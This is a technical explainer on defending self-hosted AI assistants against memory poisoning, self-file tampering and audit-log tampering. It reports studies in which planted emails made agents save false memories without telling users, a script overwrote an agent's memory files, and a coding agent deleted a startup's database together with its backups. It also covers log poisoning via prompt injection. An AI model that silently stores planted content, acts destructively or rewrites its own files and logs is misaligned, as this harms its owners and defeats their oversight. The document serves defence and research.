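A write to memory is more dangerous if the owner doesn't know about it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false memory without the assistant mentioning it. They placed the email among harmless ones on a real mail server, and the assistant read the inbox either at its user's request or during an unattended background check. They then asked an ordinary question in a new session to see whether the false memory affected the assistant.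 They counted an attack as a full success only if the assistant saved the false memory, did not tell the user and later relied on it.

The researchers trained a separate model to write the emails and tested it on 56 cases excluded from its training. They then repeated the attended test, but the user's request now also asked the assistant to report what it had checked and done.

| Assistant and model | Full success, unattended | Full success, on request | Full success with a report | Memory written despite the report |
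|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes Agent, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Code SDK agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |
| Claude Code SDK agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |

Asking the assistant to report changes to its memory reduced fully successful attacks on OpenClaw to one case in 56. But the assistant still saved the false memory in about two thirds of cases, and the memory influenced its later behaviour in almost half. The report helped only because an attentive user could have spotted the change and removed it. A user who skims the reply gets little protection, and during an unattended check there may be no reply to read.

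It would be safer for the program itself to show the new lines in memory beside each answer, or at the owner's next visit if the run was unattended.

The high success rates partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which planting a memory directly had changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. This selection raises the share of memories that later affect behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the assistant saved 96.4% of them during unattended checks. The attacker's skill also mattered a great deal, as five simpler, hand-written methods had no full successes against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

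### Checks before the write

Microsoft says Copilot has two checks on what enters memory. Classifiers look for prompt injection and remove it before anything reaches memory. A second check compares each explicit memory write with what the user asked for. For example, a request to summarise an inbox does not justify saving new bank details. Microsoft publishes no success rates for either check.

Comparing a memory write with the owner's request is more promising, because poisoned text often looks innocent. The best ready-made injection detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 67.7% of poisoning attempts overall, but only 42.5% of those with no explicit instruction. For example, a false statement that the office has changed its Wi-Fi login page does not look suspicious, but the program can still check who supplied it and whether the owner wanted it kept.

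Zhang and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm sensitive writes. For a personal assistant, these would include payment details, addresses where data may be sent, login pages and any rule about what the assistant may do without asking. A preference for window seats can be saved without confirmation. The program should decide which entries need confirmation, using a fixed list of categories where it can, because a manipulated model could label a payment rule as a preference.

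### What the store has to record

Some attacks bypass the assistant's memory tool. Cisco tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a code project from an untrusted source. The user approved installing the project's packages, and a script in one of them overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. The agent loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt and treated them as authoritative. When the researchers asked it where to keep an access key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source code and gave no warning.

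Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives a false memory less authority but does not stop an attacker from writing one. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that it expects users to vet the software they install. OpenClaw's developers similarly trust anyone who can modify the gateway's files. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* discusses the same case, but its author took part in the Cisco research, so it is not independent confirmation.

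Under that policy, the memory file alone cannot show that an entry is genuine. Each entry needs a record of its source, which the program adds when it saves the entry. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes storing the content with its origin, scope, time of writing and permitted uses. The origin can be the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. The program determines the origin from the channel the content arrived through and ignores any claims in the text about its origin. If an entry has no valid record, as in the Cisco case, the assistant can treat it as outside content.

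The record of an entry's origin also has to survive rewriting, which is harder. When an assistant reads a web page and saves a note in its own words, the note looks like the assistant's own conclusion. Louck calls this laundering and describes two other forms, in which a trusted tool repeats what an outsider supplied or several planted items appear to confirm one another. *MemLineage* (2026) addresses part of the problem by signing each entry with a key and tracking which earlier entries it came from. Louck objects that a paraphrase can break this link, after which the system trusts the entry by default. Louck instead proposes treating anything derived from outside content as outside content, however many times the assistant rewrites it.

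As with signed identity files, the assistant must not be able to access the keys, and source labels need the same protection. *MemLineage* assumes that the host process keeps the keys safe. On an ordinary OpenClaw installation, this would require the operator to run the tools under a separate account.

### Facts, instructions and expiry dates

Storing facts separately from instructions prevents the simplest attacks. An assistant can then use a stored web page to answer a question about opening hours without following any instructions on the page. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agent memory, keeps authenticated facts in a separate zone from claims made by untrusted sources.

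Separating facts from instructions offers only limited protection, because a false fact can have the same effect as an instruction. If memory contains the wrong email address for the owner's accountant, the assistant will send the owner's tax return to a stranger when asked to send it to the accountant. Facts that determine who receives something, where money goes or which page asks for a password therefore need the same care as instructions.

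Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do harm, and they also remove true entries that have gone out of date. None of the studies described here measured how much protection they give. Waiting alone does not seem to solve the problem. In tests by Louck, attacks on an undefended agent still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time after up to eight intervening sessions. An entry about next week's delivery can expire the day after the delivery. An entry about an allergy should not expire, although the assistant could occasionally ask the owner to confirm it. The program should count from the date of the original source, since otherwise each new summary would postpone the expiry of an old falsehood.

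Owners can review memories more easily in OpenClaw than in many other assistants because it stores them in readable text files, while some systems use databases that need special tools to inspect. Zhang and colleagues still assume that users will not routinely check their assistant's memories, and that manual checks become less practical as the volume grows. Recording each memory's source would make review much quicker, because owners could skip entries from their own messages and read only those from outside.

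### Checking an entry again when it comes back

An entry that was harmless when the assistant saved it can become a problem later. Microsoft recommends treating retrieval as "a risk decision" and rechecking each memory for relevance, freshness and tampering. Dash and colleagues suggest that the program could also give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or withhold them.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports that earlier work found withholding whole records could reduce authorised use by up to 40 percentage points. A single email from a school may contain the term dates, a request for a payment and a rumour about a teacher. An assistant that must accept or refuse the whole email can store the dates only by also storing the payment request and the rumour.

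*SAFE-Mem* therefore labels each claim separately. A claim's kind is what it would bind if the assistant accepted it. Its authority is the strongest kind of claim that its source may establish, and its scope is whom that authority covers. The school can establish when term starts, so the assistant may use that date in an answer, but the school cannot establish that the parent has agreed to a payment. Labelling claims takes more work than labelling whole records, and dividing up the email incorrectly could give a claim too much or too little authority.

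Retrieval is also the best place to deal with biased advice. If the assistant recommends a product because its manufacturer planted a memory, a check on the assistant's actions won't help, because the owner makes the purchase. The assistant can still use the entry as long as it names the source, for example by saying that the product's own website calls it the market leader.

### What origin-bound authority guarantees

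The last control applies when the assistant is about to do something with consequences, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. Louck proposes a check that runs outside the model:

1. Find the value that matters most in the action, such as the payee or recipient.
2. If no retrieved entry from an outside source points to that value, allow the action.
3. Otherwise, allow it if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value.
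4. If they do not, allow it only with a new approval from the user for that exact action.
5. Refuse it in all other cases.

The approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount. If the payee changes after the user approves, the approval is void. Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared data supplier.

The guarantee is that no memory from an untrusted outside source can cause a consequential action without that confirmation or approval. It depends on three assumptions: the program labels every source correctly, the attacker cannot break the cryptography, and the attacker does not control the channel through which the user gives approval. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary answers, so a false memory can still mislead the owner.

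Louck used a program to check the rule in every reachable state of a formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. The rule held in all 3,270 states. A further automated check found that if a set of safety conditions holds in a state, no single step can break them. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning applies to any number of memories and sessions, but leaves a complete machine-checked proof to future work. These results cover only the rule, so they do not extend to an assistant that applies it incorrectly.

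Louck also compared five designs across eight models, reproducing the general approach of each existing defence. In the table, a laundered attack disguises the source of the planted content. The last column gives the share of legitimate but unconfirmed actions that went ahead without asking the user.

| Basis for trusting a memory | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
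|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| How trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Links to earlier entries | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Controls within one session, assuming memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Origin, with confirmation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Origin-bound authority stopped all 192 attempts at each type of laundering. The check took about 1.3 microseconds and needed no extra model call. However, the user has to approve every action that rests on outside information unless two trusted sources confirm it. A company may have a supplier register and a bank service that can both confirm an account number, but a household usually has neither for its plumber, so the owner would have to approve many first payments in person. Louck leaves open how often two such sources exist in practice.

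Step 2 is the hardest part to implement because the program must identify which memory led the model to a particular value, and the model doesn't provide a reliable account of that. Louck used text matching in one supporting study and acknowledges that an attacker could evade it. Compromised sources are another limit. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, although requiring a third source stopped the attacks.

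*PerMIT* avoids some of the uncertainty with a stricter rule. A value in a sensitive action must match, character for character, something the user typed or something the user confirmed for that tool. Text the assistant composed can't authorize an action by itself, and the model sees only a reference number for untrusted content until someone endorses it. The design therefore doesn't need to trace the model's reasoning. The drawback is rigidity, since an account number typed with spaces would presumably not match the same number without them. The design's machine-checked guarantees don't cover timing, compromised parts of the protective program or the accuracy of any language model used as a verifier.

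### Choosing among the controls

| Control | Main benefit | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow policy on what to save | Fewer false entries | The assistant forgets more |
| Record of each entry's source | Makes later checks possible | Wrong labels mislead every later check |
| Separate facts and instructions | Stops stored text from acting as an order | False facts can still cause harm |
| Expiry dates | Limit how long an entry has influence | Useful facts disappear, and quick attacks still work |
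| Owner review | Catches changes that only the owner would recognise | Takes time and attention |
| Checks at retrieval | Reduce biased or outdated answers | Strict filtering hides useful information |
| Approval before consequential actions | Contains false entries that pass every other check | Interrupts the owner |

Source records should come first for a personal assistant, because retrieval checks and approval rules both depend on them. Approval for payments, door locks and messages to new recipients should come next, since these actions can do the most damage. The designer can then keep the rules for saving ordinary facts fairly relaxed. Expiry dates and regular reviews are worth adding later, mainly to keep the memory store accurate.

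### An entry to keep but never treat as permission

Suppose a letting agent emails a tenant that an engineer will service the boiler on Thursday at ten and will need to get in. The tenant's assistant reads the email during a morning summary. It can also operate the smart lock on the front door. The appointment is true and useful, so the assistant should save it:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | The letting agent says an engineer will service the boiler on Thursday at ten and will need access |
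| Source | Email from an outside sender |
| Permitted use | Answering questions and giving reminders |
| Expiry | End of Thursday |

On Wednesday evening, the tenant asks what is happening the next day. The assistant mentions the visit and says the information came from the letting agent. At ten on Thursday, someone claiming to be the engineer sends a message asking for the door to be unlocked. The assistant retrieves the memory entry about the visit, which is relevant, current and correct, but came from an outside sender. The new message also comes from outside, so the match between them isn't confirmation from a trusted source.

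The program therefore asks the tenant whether to unlock the front door once, now. The tenant looks at the doorbell camera and agrees. That approval covers one unlocking and doesn't alter the stored entry, so a second request an hour later would need new approval. If the tenant had typed an instruction on Wednesday to let the engineer in at ten, the assistant could have relied on that, but only for the day and door it named.

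The source record matters most if the assistant tidies its notes on Wednesday night and shortens the entry to "Boiler engineer has access on Thursday", which sounds as if the tenant has already decided. The shortened entry is still labelled with the email it came from, so the assistant keeps the door locked until the tenant approves.

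## Locking, monitoring and restoring the assistant's own files

The source labels on memories and the approved copies of identity files both need protection from outside the assistant. The operating system can provide some of it because it carries out every file change, so it can refuse, record or help undo each one. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen et al.) tests how well Linux does each of these once an attacker controls the assistant. It finds that Linux can do all three, but its standard tools struggle to treat malicious updates differently from legitimate ones.

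### Why a good write and a bad one can look the same

Suppose an owner tells the assistant the landlord's new bank account number, and the assistant adds it to MEMORY.md. The next day, hidden text in an email leads the assistant to add a different number for the landlord. Both edits append a line of the same length to the same file, under the assistant's user account. A defence that checks only the user account, the file, the operation and the size of the change cannot distinguish the two edits, so it must allow both or refuse both.

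The study states the condition for a file R as follows:

```
∃ a ∈ A(R), ∃ ℓ ∈ L(R) : π_O(a) = π_O(ℓ)
```

A(R) is the set of changes an attacker might cause to the file, and L(R) is the set of legitimate changes. O is what a particular defence can observe, and π_O(x) is the information it receives about a change x. In words, at least one malicious change gives the defence exactly the same information as some legitimate change.

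The condition does not hold for every file or every defence. If the assistant never has a legitimate reason to change a file, L(R) is empty and a complete ban blocks no legitimate changes. A defence that could also check whether the owner had approved a line could tell the two account numbers apart. The researchers do not claim that every attack looks like a legitimate update, or that operating-system software could never read a file's contents. But reading the contents would not help much in this example, because both numbers are plausible.

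### The test set-up

The researchers ran openclaw-core, a reduced version of OpenClaw that keeps its main loop and file loading but has no gateway, chat channels or plugins, on Ubuntu Linux. They assumed that the attacker had no direct access to the machine but had already taken control of the assistant's decisions through something it read. The results therefore show what a compromised assistant can do to its own files, but not how often attackers manage to compromise an assistant this way. They also assumed that the monitoring and backup tools ran under a separate account, which an operator would have to set up.

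The researchers sorted attacks by target, method and size. The targets were the instruction files, the memory store and the configuration. An attack could modify a file, add to it, delete it, or change its permissions so that the assistant could no longer read it. Changing permissions can work because an assistant may carry on without a file it cannot open. Sizes ranged from the whole file down to four bytes or fewer, which is enough to change a digit or flip a setting. Excluding combinations that made no sense left 23 attack types.

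The researchers then collected 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, a poisoned message, file or tool result led the model to make a lasting malicious change. In the other 20, they carried out the operation themselves from the assistant's account, for example by deleting a file, so these runs don't show that a model would have done it.

For comparison, they set aside 60 normal runs, three for each of 20 scenarios. The scenarios covered coding, knowledge work, operations (looking after systems and settings) and general assistance. The assistant changed at least one of its own files in 32 of these runs.

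### What file locks stop

Making MEMORY.md read-only in the ordinary way did not stop every attack. An account that owns a file can usually make it writable again, and an account that can write to the folder can delete or replace the file. Three stronger controls blocked all six operations tested, which included overwriting, shortening and deleting the file. These were Linux's immutable flag, which prevents changes until an administrator removes the flag; AppArmor, which restricts what a given program may access; and Landlock, which lets a program limit its own access and that of anything it starts.

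All three controls also blocked a matching update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same account and fell under the same rule. The test covered one memory file, so it does not prove that these controls close every route on every installation.

The refusals matter more for files the assistant needs to change often. In July, an earlier version of *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* estimated the effect by replaying recorded activity and counting the updates each lock would have refused. Each row in the table adds to the locks in the rows above it, and the last four columns show the share of legitimate updates still allowed.

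| Files locked | Attack types blocked | Coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| AGENTS.md, TOOLS.md (notes on using tools) | 39% | 100% | 100% | 61% | 92% |
| openclaw.json, HEARTBEAT.md, credentials | 61% | 100% | 100% | 11% | 69% |
| MEMORY.md | 70% | 93% | 90% | 9% | 31% |
| Daily logs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

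The coding and research assistants lost no updates when the instructions and settings were locked, because they never changed those files. The operations assistant lost 89% of its updates, which were mostly to openclaw.json. With the daily logs locked as well, none of the assistants could save anything to memory. The percentages in the second column assume that each lock holds, but the later tests showed that ordinary read-only permissions often fail.

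NVIDIA's NemoClaw offers a stronger lock. According to a preview of NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, by default the assistant can change its own settings, and could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server. For always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, NVIDIA recommends locking the configuration after setup. The operator applies the lock from outside the sandbox. The lock also covers the skills, memory and workspace folders, but leaves the session folders writable so that the assistant can still save conversations. An operator who wants the assistant to keep learning would have to exempt the memory files.

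NemoClaw also keeps a hash of openclaw.json, but by default the assistant's own account owns the hash, so a match is weak evidence that the file is unchanged. Once an administrator owns the hash, NemoClaw refuses to start if the file doesn't match it. A further set of hashes, stored outside the sandbox, can reveal changes made after the operator locks the files. These hashes can't show that the files were clean when they were locked, so the operator needs to inspect them before locking.

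NemoClaw uses Landlock too, but silently skips it on Linux kernels older than 5.13, so operators should check the kernel version before relying on it. Changing the Landlock rules later requires recreating the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*.

### What change detectors catch

If the assistant must be able to write to a file, the operator can still check it for suspicious changes afterwards. The simplest detector in the study was AIDE, which compares files before and after a run and reports any difference. It caught 52 of the 55 attacks but also flagged 32 of the 60 normal runs, exactly those in which the assistant had changed one of its own files. AIDE is therefore good at recording changes, but it doesn't distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones.

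CART, a decision tree trained on examples of normal and malicious writes, was much more selective, flagging only three of the 60 normal runs. It classifies changes by features such as size and timing. It could not assess 32 of the attacks because they had no write whose size it could measure, and it detected 15 of the remaining 23.

The table compares these two with four other detectors. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system. The percentages are 95% confidence intervals for the share of attacks caught.

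| Detector | What raises an alarm | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any difference in the files | 52 of 55 (87.5–100%) | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | A system call that matches a rule about the assistant's files | 66.7–88.7% | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of system calls | 100% | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 73.2–95.1% of the 41 it could process | 35 of the 47 it could process |
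| Statistical detector | A size or timing unusual for that file and workload | 70.8–100% of the 23 it could assess | 7 of 60 |
| CART | A size and timing pattern learned from examples | 15 of 23 (41.9–90%) | 3 of 60 |

None of the six combined wide coverage with few false alarms. Specifying which workload the statistical detector was monitoring reduced the number of flagged normal runs only from ten to seven.

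The July abstract of *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* was more optimistic than the later version. It described a combination of locks, workload-specific detection and regular backups as effective against most attack types, with only four of the 23 types still open, all of them small changes to memory. But the detector also flagged between 8% and 36% of legitimate updates, depending on the workload. The later version concludes that standard operating-system defences lack the information needed to cover many kinds of attack while still letting legitimate updates through. This conclusion is safer to rely on because it is based on attacks the researchers carried out and normal runs they set aside in advance.

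### 1,000 sessions with one attack

False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant runs 1,000 sessions and exactly one contains an attack. The study's rates then give the following results.

| | AIDE | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms | 999 × 32/60 ≈ 533 | 999 × 3/60 ≈ 50 |
| Chance of catching the attack | 52/55 ≈ 95% | 15/55 ≈ 27% |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 565 | About 1 in 184 |

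The calculation counts 32 attacks as misses because CART could not assess them. The study excludes them from CART's score, which is fair when comparing methods but does not help an owner whose file has been deleted.

At two minutes per alarm, an owner would need almost 18 hours to check AIDE's false alarms and less than two hours to check CART's, but CART would probably miss the attack.

The rate of one attack in 1,000 sessions is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that each session raises at most one alarm, that the attack is equally likely to resemble any of the 55 in the study, and that normal sessions resemble the 60 test runs. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. The study's confidence intervals correspond to 333 to 733 false alarms for AIDE and 0 to 133 for CART.

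The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the type of work. Across the study's 236 normal runs, the coding assistant changed one of its own files in 15% of its runs, and the knowledge-work assistant did so in 83%. AIDE would therefore raise about 150 false alarms per 1,000 coding sessions and about 830 per 1,000 knowledge-work sessions.

An operator can make AIDE far more useful by having it monitor only files that should rarely change. In the July recordings, the assistants made almost no legitimate changes to SOUL.md, AGENTS.md or IDENTITY.md, so alarms about these files would be rare enough to investigate properly. The memory files would still need another form of protection.

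### Keeping backups out of the assistant's reach

In the study's recovery tests, backups restored the files after all eight attacks. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, only copies that the assistant's account could not change survived. The July version included an attack that deleted both MEMORY.md and the backup folder, and in all 80 trials nothing was left to restore from.

An accident in April 2026 showed the same weakness outside the laboratory. A coding agent deleted the live database of the startup PocketOS with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so the request deleted them too. Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI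 agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

Under that policy, Railway waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. Such a delay gives an owner time to reverse a sudden deletion, but it would not help with a false memory that goes unnoticed for three weeks.

OpenClaw's *Backup* describes scheduled backups to a remote location, but the gateway needs access to that location and its passwords. If the assistant's tools run under the gateway's account without a sandbox, a compromised assistant could probably access them too. It is safer to have a backup program under a different account copy the files and keep the copies where the assistant's account cannot write. OpenClaw can show that program's results in its own backup status, but it relies on what the program reports and does not check the copies.

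The operator should also confirm that the backup includes workspace files such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's Git backups contain databases but not these files. A full archive includes them unless the operator excludes the workspace, but it also contains credentials, so the operator has to guard it as carefully as the live installation.

### Lock, approve, or allow and back up

Locking suits files that the assistant rarely needs to change, and allowing changes with a backup suits files that it changes all the time. For files in between, the operator can lock the file and add a separate approval step. The assistant writes its proposed change elsewhere, and a program running under another account copies it into the locked file once the owner has approved the exact text. The program can check whether the owner agreed to the change, which an ordinary write doesn't show.

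| File | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, IDENTITY.md | Lock after setup | The assistants in the study almost never needed to change them |
| USER.md | Separate approval | The general assistant updated it during normal work |
| TOOLS.md | Lock, or separate approval for an operations assistant | Only the operations assistant lost updates when it was locked |
| openclaw.json | Lock, or separate approval for an operations assistant | Only the operations assistant updated it during normal work |
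| HEARTBEAT.md | Lock, and keep progress notes in memory | The general assistant wrote to it at every scheduled check, so a lock alone would cost it those updates |
| MEMORY.md and daily logs | Allow and back up | Every assistant in the study needed to write to them |

Chen and colleagues call for defences that take account of what each file does, but they did not build or test an approval program, so the middle option has less supporting evidence than the other two.

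*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a different way to demand less of the owner's attention. Its filesystem would show which files each command had read or changed and let the user or the assistant undo any change, so most changes would need no advance approval. It would ask first only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret.

This would suit the memory store well. However, undoing a change to MEMORY.md does not reverse a payment the assistant made because of a false entry, so the approval rule for payments has to stay in place.

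### Choosing a restore point

The newest backup may already contain the malicious change, and an old one may lack weeks of useful updates. Suppose a false line enters MEMORY.md on Tuesday 3 November, and the owner notices it on Friday 20 November. OpenClaw has made a backup every night, and the operator has set it to keep the newest copy from each of the last seven days and each of the last four weeks. All seven daily copies and the weekly copies from 8 and 15 November contain the false line, but the weekly copy from Sunday 1 November is clean. If the operator had kept only the daily copies, none of the remaining backups would be clean.

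The owner can find the right copy by looking for the most recent one without the suspicious line. OpenClaw's backup verification command doesn't help with this, because it checks that the archive is complete and undamaged, and an intact copy of a poisoned file passes.

Restoring everything from 1 November would erase nearly three weeks of legitimate updates. OpenClaw restores an archive into a new folder and never overwrites the live installation, so the owner can avoid most of this loss by comparing the two versions of MEMORY.md, removing the false line, and keeping later entries unrelated to it.

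The harder part is deciding which later entries depend on the false one. The researchers point out that a poisoned memory may spread to the instructions and from there to the configuration, so the owner has to compare all three. Locks also reduce this work, because if the assistant could not write to AGENTS.md or openclaw.json during those weeks, it cannot have spread the false line to them.

The number of updates lost in a full rollback depends on the assistant's work and the interval between backups. In the July version's simulation, restoring the operations assistant lost an average of four updates when backups ran every five events and 35 when they ran every 60. The recordings of the other three workloads were too short to test the longer intervals.

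The later version counted how many of its own files an assistant changed in each normal run. The average was about one, and 86 of the 236 runs changed none. The coding assistant averaged 0.15 and the operations assistant 2.09. The owner of a coding assistant can therefore often restore an older copy in full and lose very little, while the owner of an operations assistant will usually do better to compare the files and repair them line by line. In either case, OpenClaw's instructions are to stop the gateway before moving the recovered files into place, and to run `openclaw doctor` before restarting the gateway.

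## Keeping audit logs that a compromised assistant cannot rewrite

To choose a clean backup, an owner needs to know when a false line entered MEMORY.md and what the assistant did afterwards. The assistant's records may show this, but they normally belong to the same user account that its tools run under, so an attacker who controls the assistant may be able to change the records as well as the memory.

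### What a useful log records

A useful log answers five questions about each action. For a payment, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The owner, through Telegram, at 09:14 |
| What had the model read? | The owner's message and an email from an outside sender |
| Which tool ran, and with what arguments? | The payment tool, £180 to an account ending 4417 |
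| Who approved it? | The owner, on the approval screen, for that account and amount |
| What changed? | The payment went through, and the assistant added a line to MEMORY.md |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a sample record for an emailed document that covers most of these. It contains the user, the tool, the recipient, a hash of the attachment, the permission that allowed the email, the time, and an identifier that links the record to matching entries in other systems' logs. The sample has no field for what the model had read. A personal assistant's log needs one, because that field is the most likely to lead to the source of a prompt injection.

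A chat transcript is a poor substitute for an audit log. Its main purpose is to let a conversation continue, and much of it is the model's own account of events. If the model writes that it has emailed the accountant, the transcript proves only that the model wrote this. An audit entry for the email comes from the program that ran the mail tool.

Transcripts can also have gaps when no attacker is involved. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such gaps in SWE-agent, a coding agent. When the model sent several tool requests in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. In tests with GPT-5.5, refused replies left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those records revealed them.

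### What OpenClaw and smaller projects keep

OpenClaw keeps a transcript, an audit ledger and an ordinary log file. According to OpenClaw, the ledger omits even filenames and web addresses, so it can show an owner that a file-writing tool ran at 09:14, but not which file the tool changed.

The log file holds the gateway's technical messages. OpenClaw's *Gateway logging* explains that the gateway starts a new file each day, by default under `/tmp/openclaw/`. When a file reaches 100 MB, the gateway starts another and keeps up to five older ones. Many Linux systems empty `/tmp` at restart, so an operator who wants a lasting record should choose another folder. The gateway avoids the default folder if that folder has the wrong owner or every account can write to it. This check protects against other users of the machine, but an operator should still assume that anyone who controls the gateway's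 account can edit all three records.

Among smaller projects, ZeroClaw acknowledges that it logs actions without a tamper-evident trail, and proposes one that would record the time, channel, user, command and risk level. Two add-ons for OpenClaw do create tamper-evident logs. One, which its developer, willamhou, presents in *How to Add Tamper-Evident Audit Trails to Your OpenClaw Assistant*, signs every tool call and keeps the entries in the user's home directory. The other, Sasana, writes one file per session inside OpenClaw's own folder. An assistant without a sandbox can normally reach the files in both locations.

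Docker separates the log from the agent more clearly. According to Docker's *Local audit logs*, a background service writes the records for Docker's own sandboxes and never deletes a finished file. It finishes a file after five minutes, 1,000 events or 50 MiB, whichever comes first. The finished files stay on the host, where an intruder with access to the host could still delete them.

### Five ways a log can fail

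ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and it covers log tampering in more detail than ATLAS does. Its entry *Indicator Removal* (2017) covers both deleting and altering traces, and notes that attackers can remove only the entries likely to attract attention. Another entry, *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), covers attackers who stop logging programs, change their settings or interfere with log forwarding.

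| Failure | Example | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The entry for a payment disappears | T1070 Indicator Removal, or T1685.006 for clearing Linux or Mac system logs |
| Alteration | The entry remains but names a different payee | T1070 Indicator Removal |
| Forged entry | The log contains an approval the owner never gave | Nearest: T1070 Indicator Removal |
| Suppressed recording | The payment happens while logging is off | T1685 Disable or Modify Tools |
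| Hostile text | An entry contains an instruction that the assistant later reads | CWE-117, a standard category of software flaw |

The first four failures usually lead to an action that nobody can trace, which OWASP covers under T8 and STRIDE under repudiation. Older threat models may cite T1562, Impair Defenses, which MITRE merged into T1685 in April 2026, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. In the same release, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026).

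Public evidence of log tampering against self-hosted assistants is limited. The clearest evidence is a low-severity advisory about hostile text and a set of laboratory tests, neither of which shows a real intruder erasing an assistant's records. Log tampering is well documented on other systems. MITRE's *Clear Linux or Mac System Logs* (2026) lists eight hacking groups and malicious programs that have cleared logs. One of them, Salt Typhoon, also stopped logs from reaching central collectors. An assistant with shell access can run many of the same commands as a human intruder, so the threat model should include log tampering even though nobody can say how often it happens.

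### Hostile text that the assistant reads later

In February 2026, OpenClaw's developers published an advisory about the fifth failure. Versions before 2026.2.13 copied some details of incoming connection requests into the log without cleaning them or limiting their length, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026). They did this even when the connection closed before it was complete. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore add text to the log without logging in. The text became a risk if the owner later asked a model to read the log, for example to find out why the gateway kept disconnecting.

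Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives the flaw a low CVSS score of 3.1. OpenClaw's advisory, quoted in Underhill's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (2026), says the impact is limited for anyone who does not feed logs to a model or other automation. In its tests, Eye Security could not reliably make the assistant misbehave because existing guardrails detected the injected text.

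The low score is reasonable for an owner who reads the logs personally, but less reassuring for one who routinely asks the assistant to diagnose itself. The fix also covers only one source of outside text in the log. At the `debug` level, for instance, OpenClaw also logs the text of WhatsApp messages. The assistant should therefore treat a log as outside content, like an email. An owner who wants help with a long log can give it to a separate agent that has no tools and can only return a summary.

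### How a hash chain exposes a change

A tamper-evident log allows someone to detect later changes, though it may not prevent them. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that the program joins the previous hash to the new entry before hashing the result. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h_0.

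Suppose a log has four entries, and an intruder changes entry 2 so that an email from a stranger appears to have come from the owner. The codes below are invented and kept short, since a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| | Original entry | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner asks for a summary of new email | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | Assistant reads an email from a stranger | 9a07 | e352 |
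| 3 | Assistant adds a backup address to USER.md | 17bd | 60f8 |
| 4 | Assistant sends the summary | c8d4 | 2b91 |

The checking program recalculates the hashes in order and finds the first mismatch at entry 2. Entries 3 and 4 still have their original text, but their hashes no longer match because each calculation includes the previous hash. If the intruder replaces the stored hash of entry 2 with e352, entry 2 passes and the first mismatch moves to entry 3.

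Someone who can rewrite the whole file can replace all three later hashes. The hash formula uses no secret, so the new chain passes every check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier to miss. If someone removes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain, and nothing in the file shows that there were ever four.

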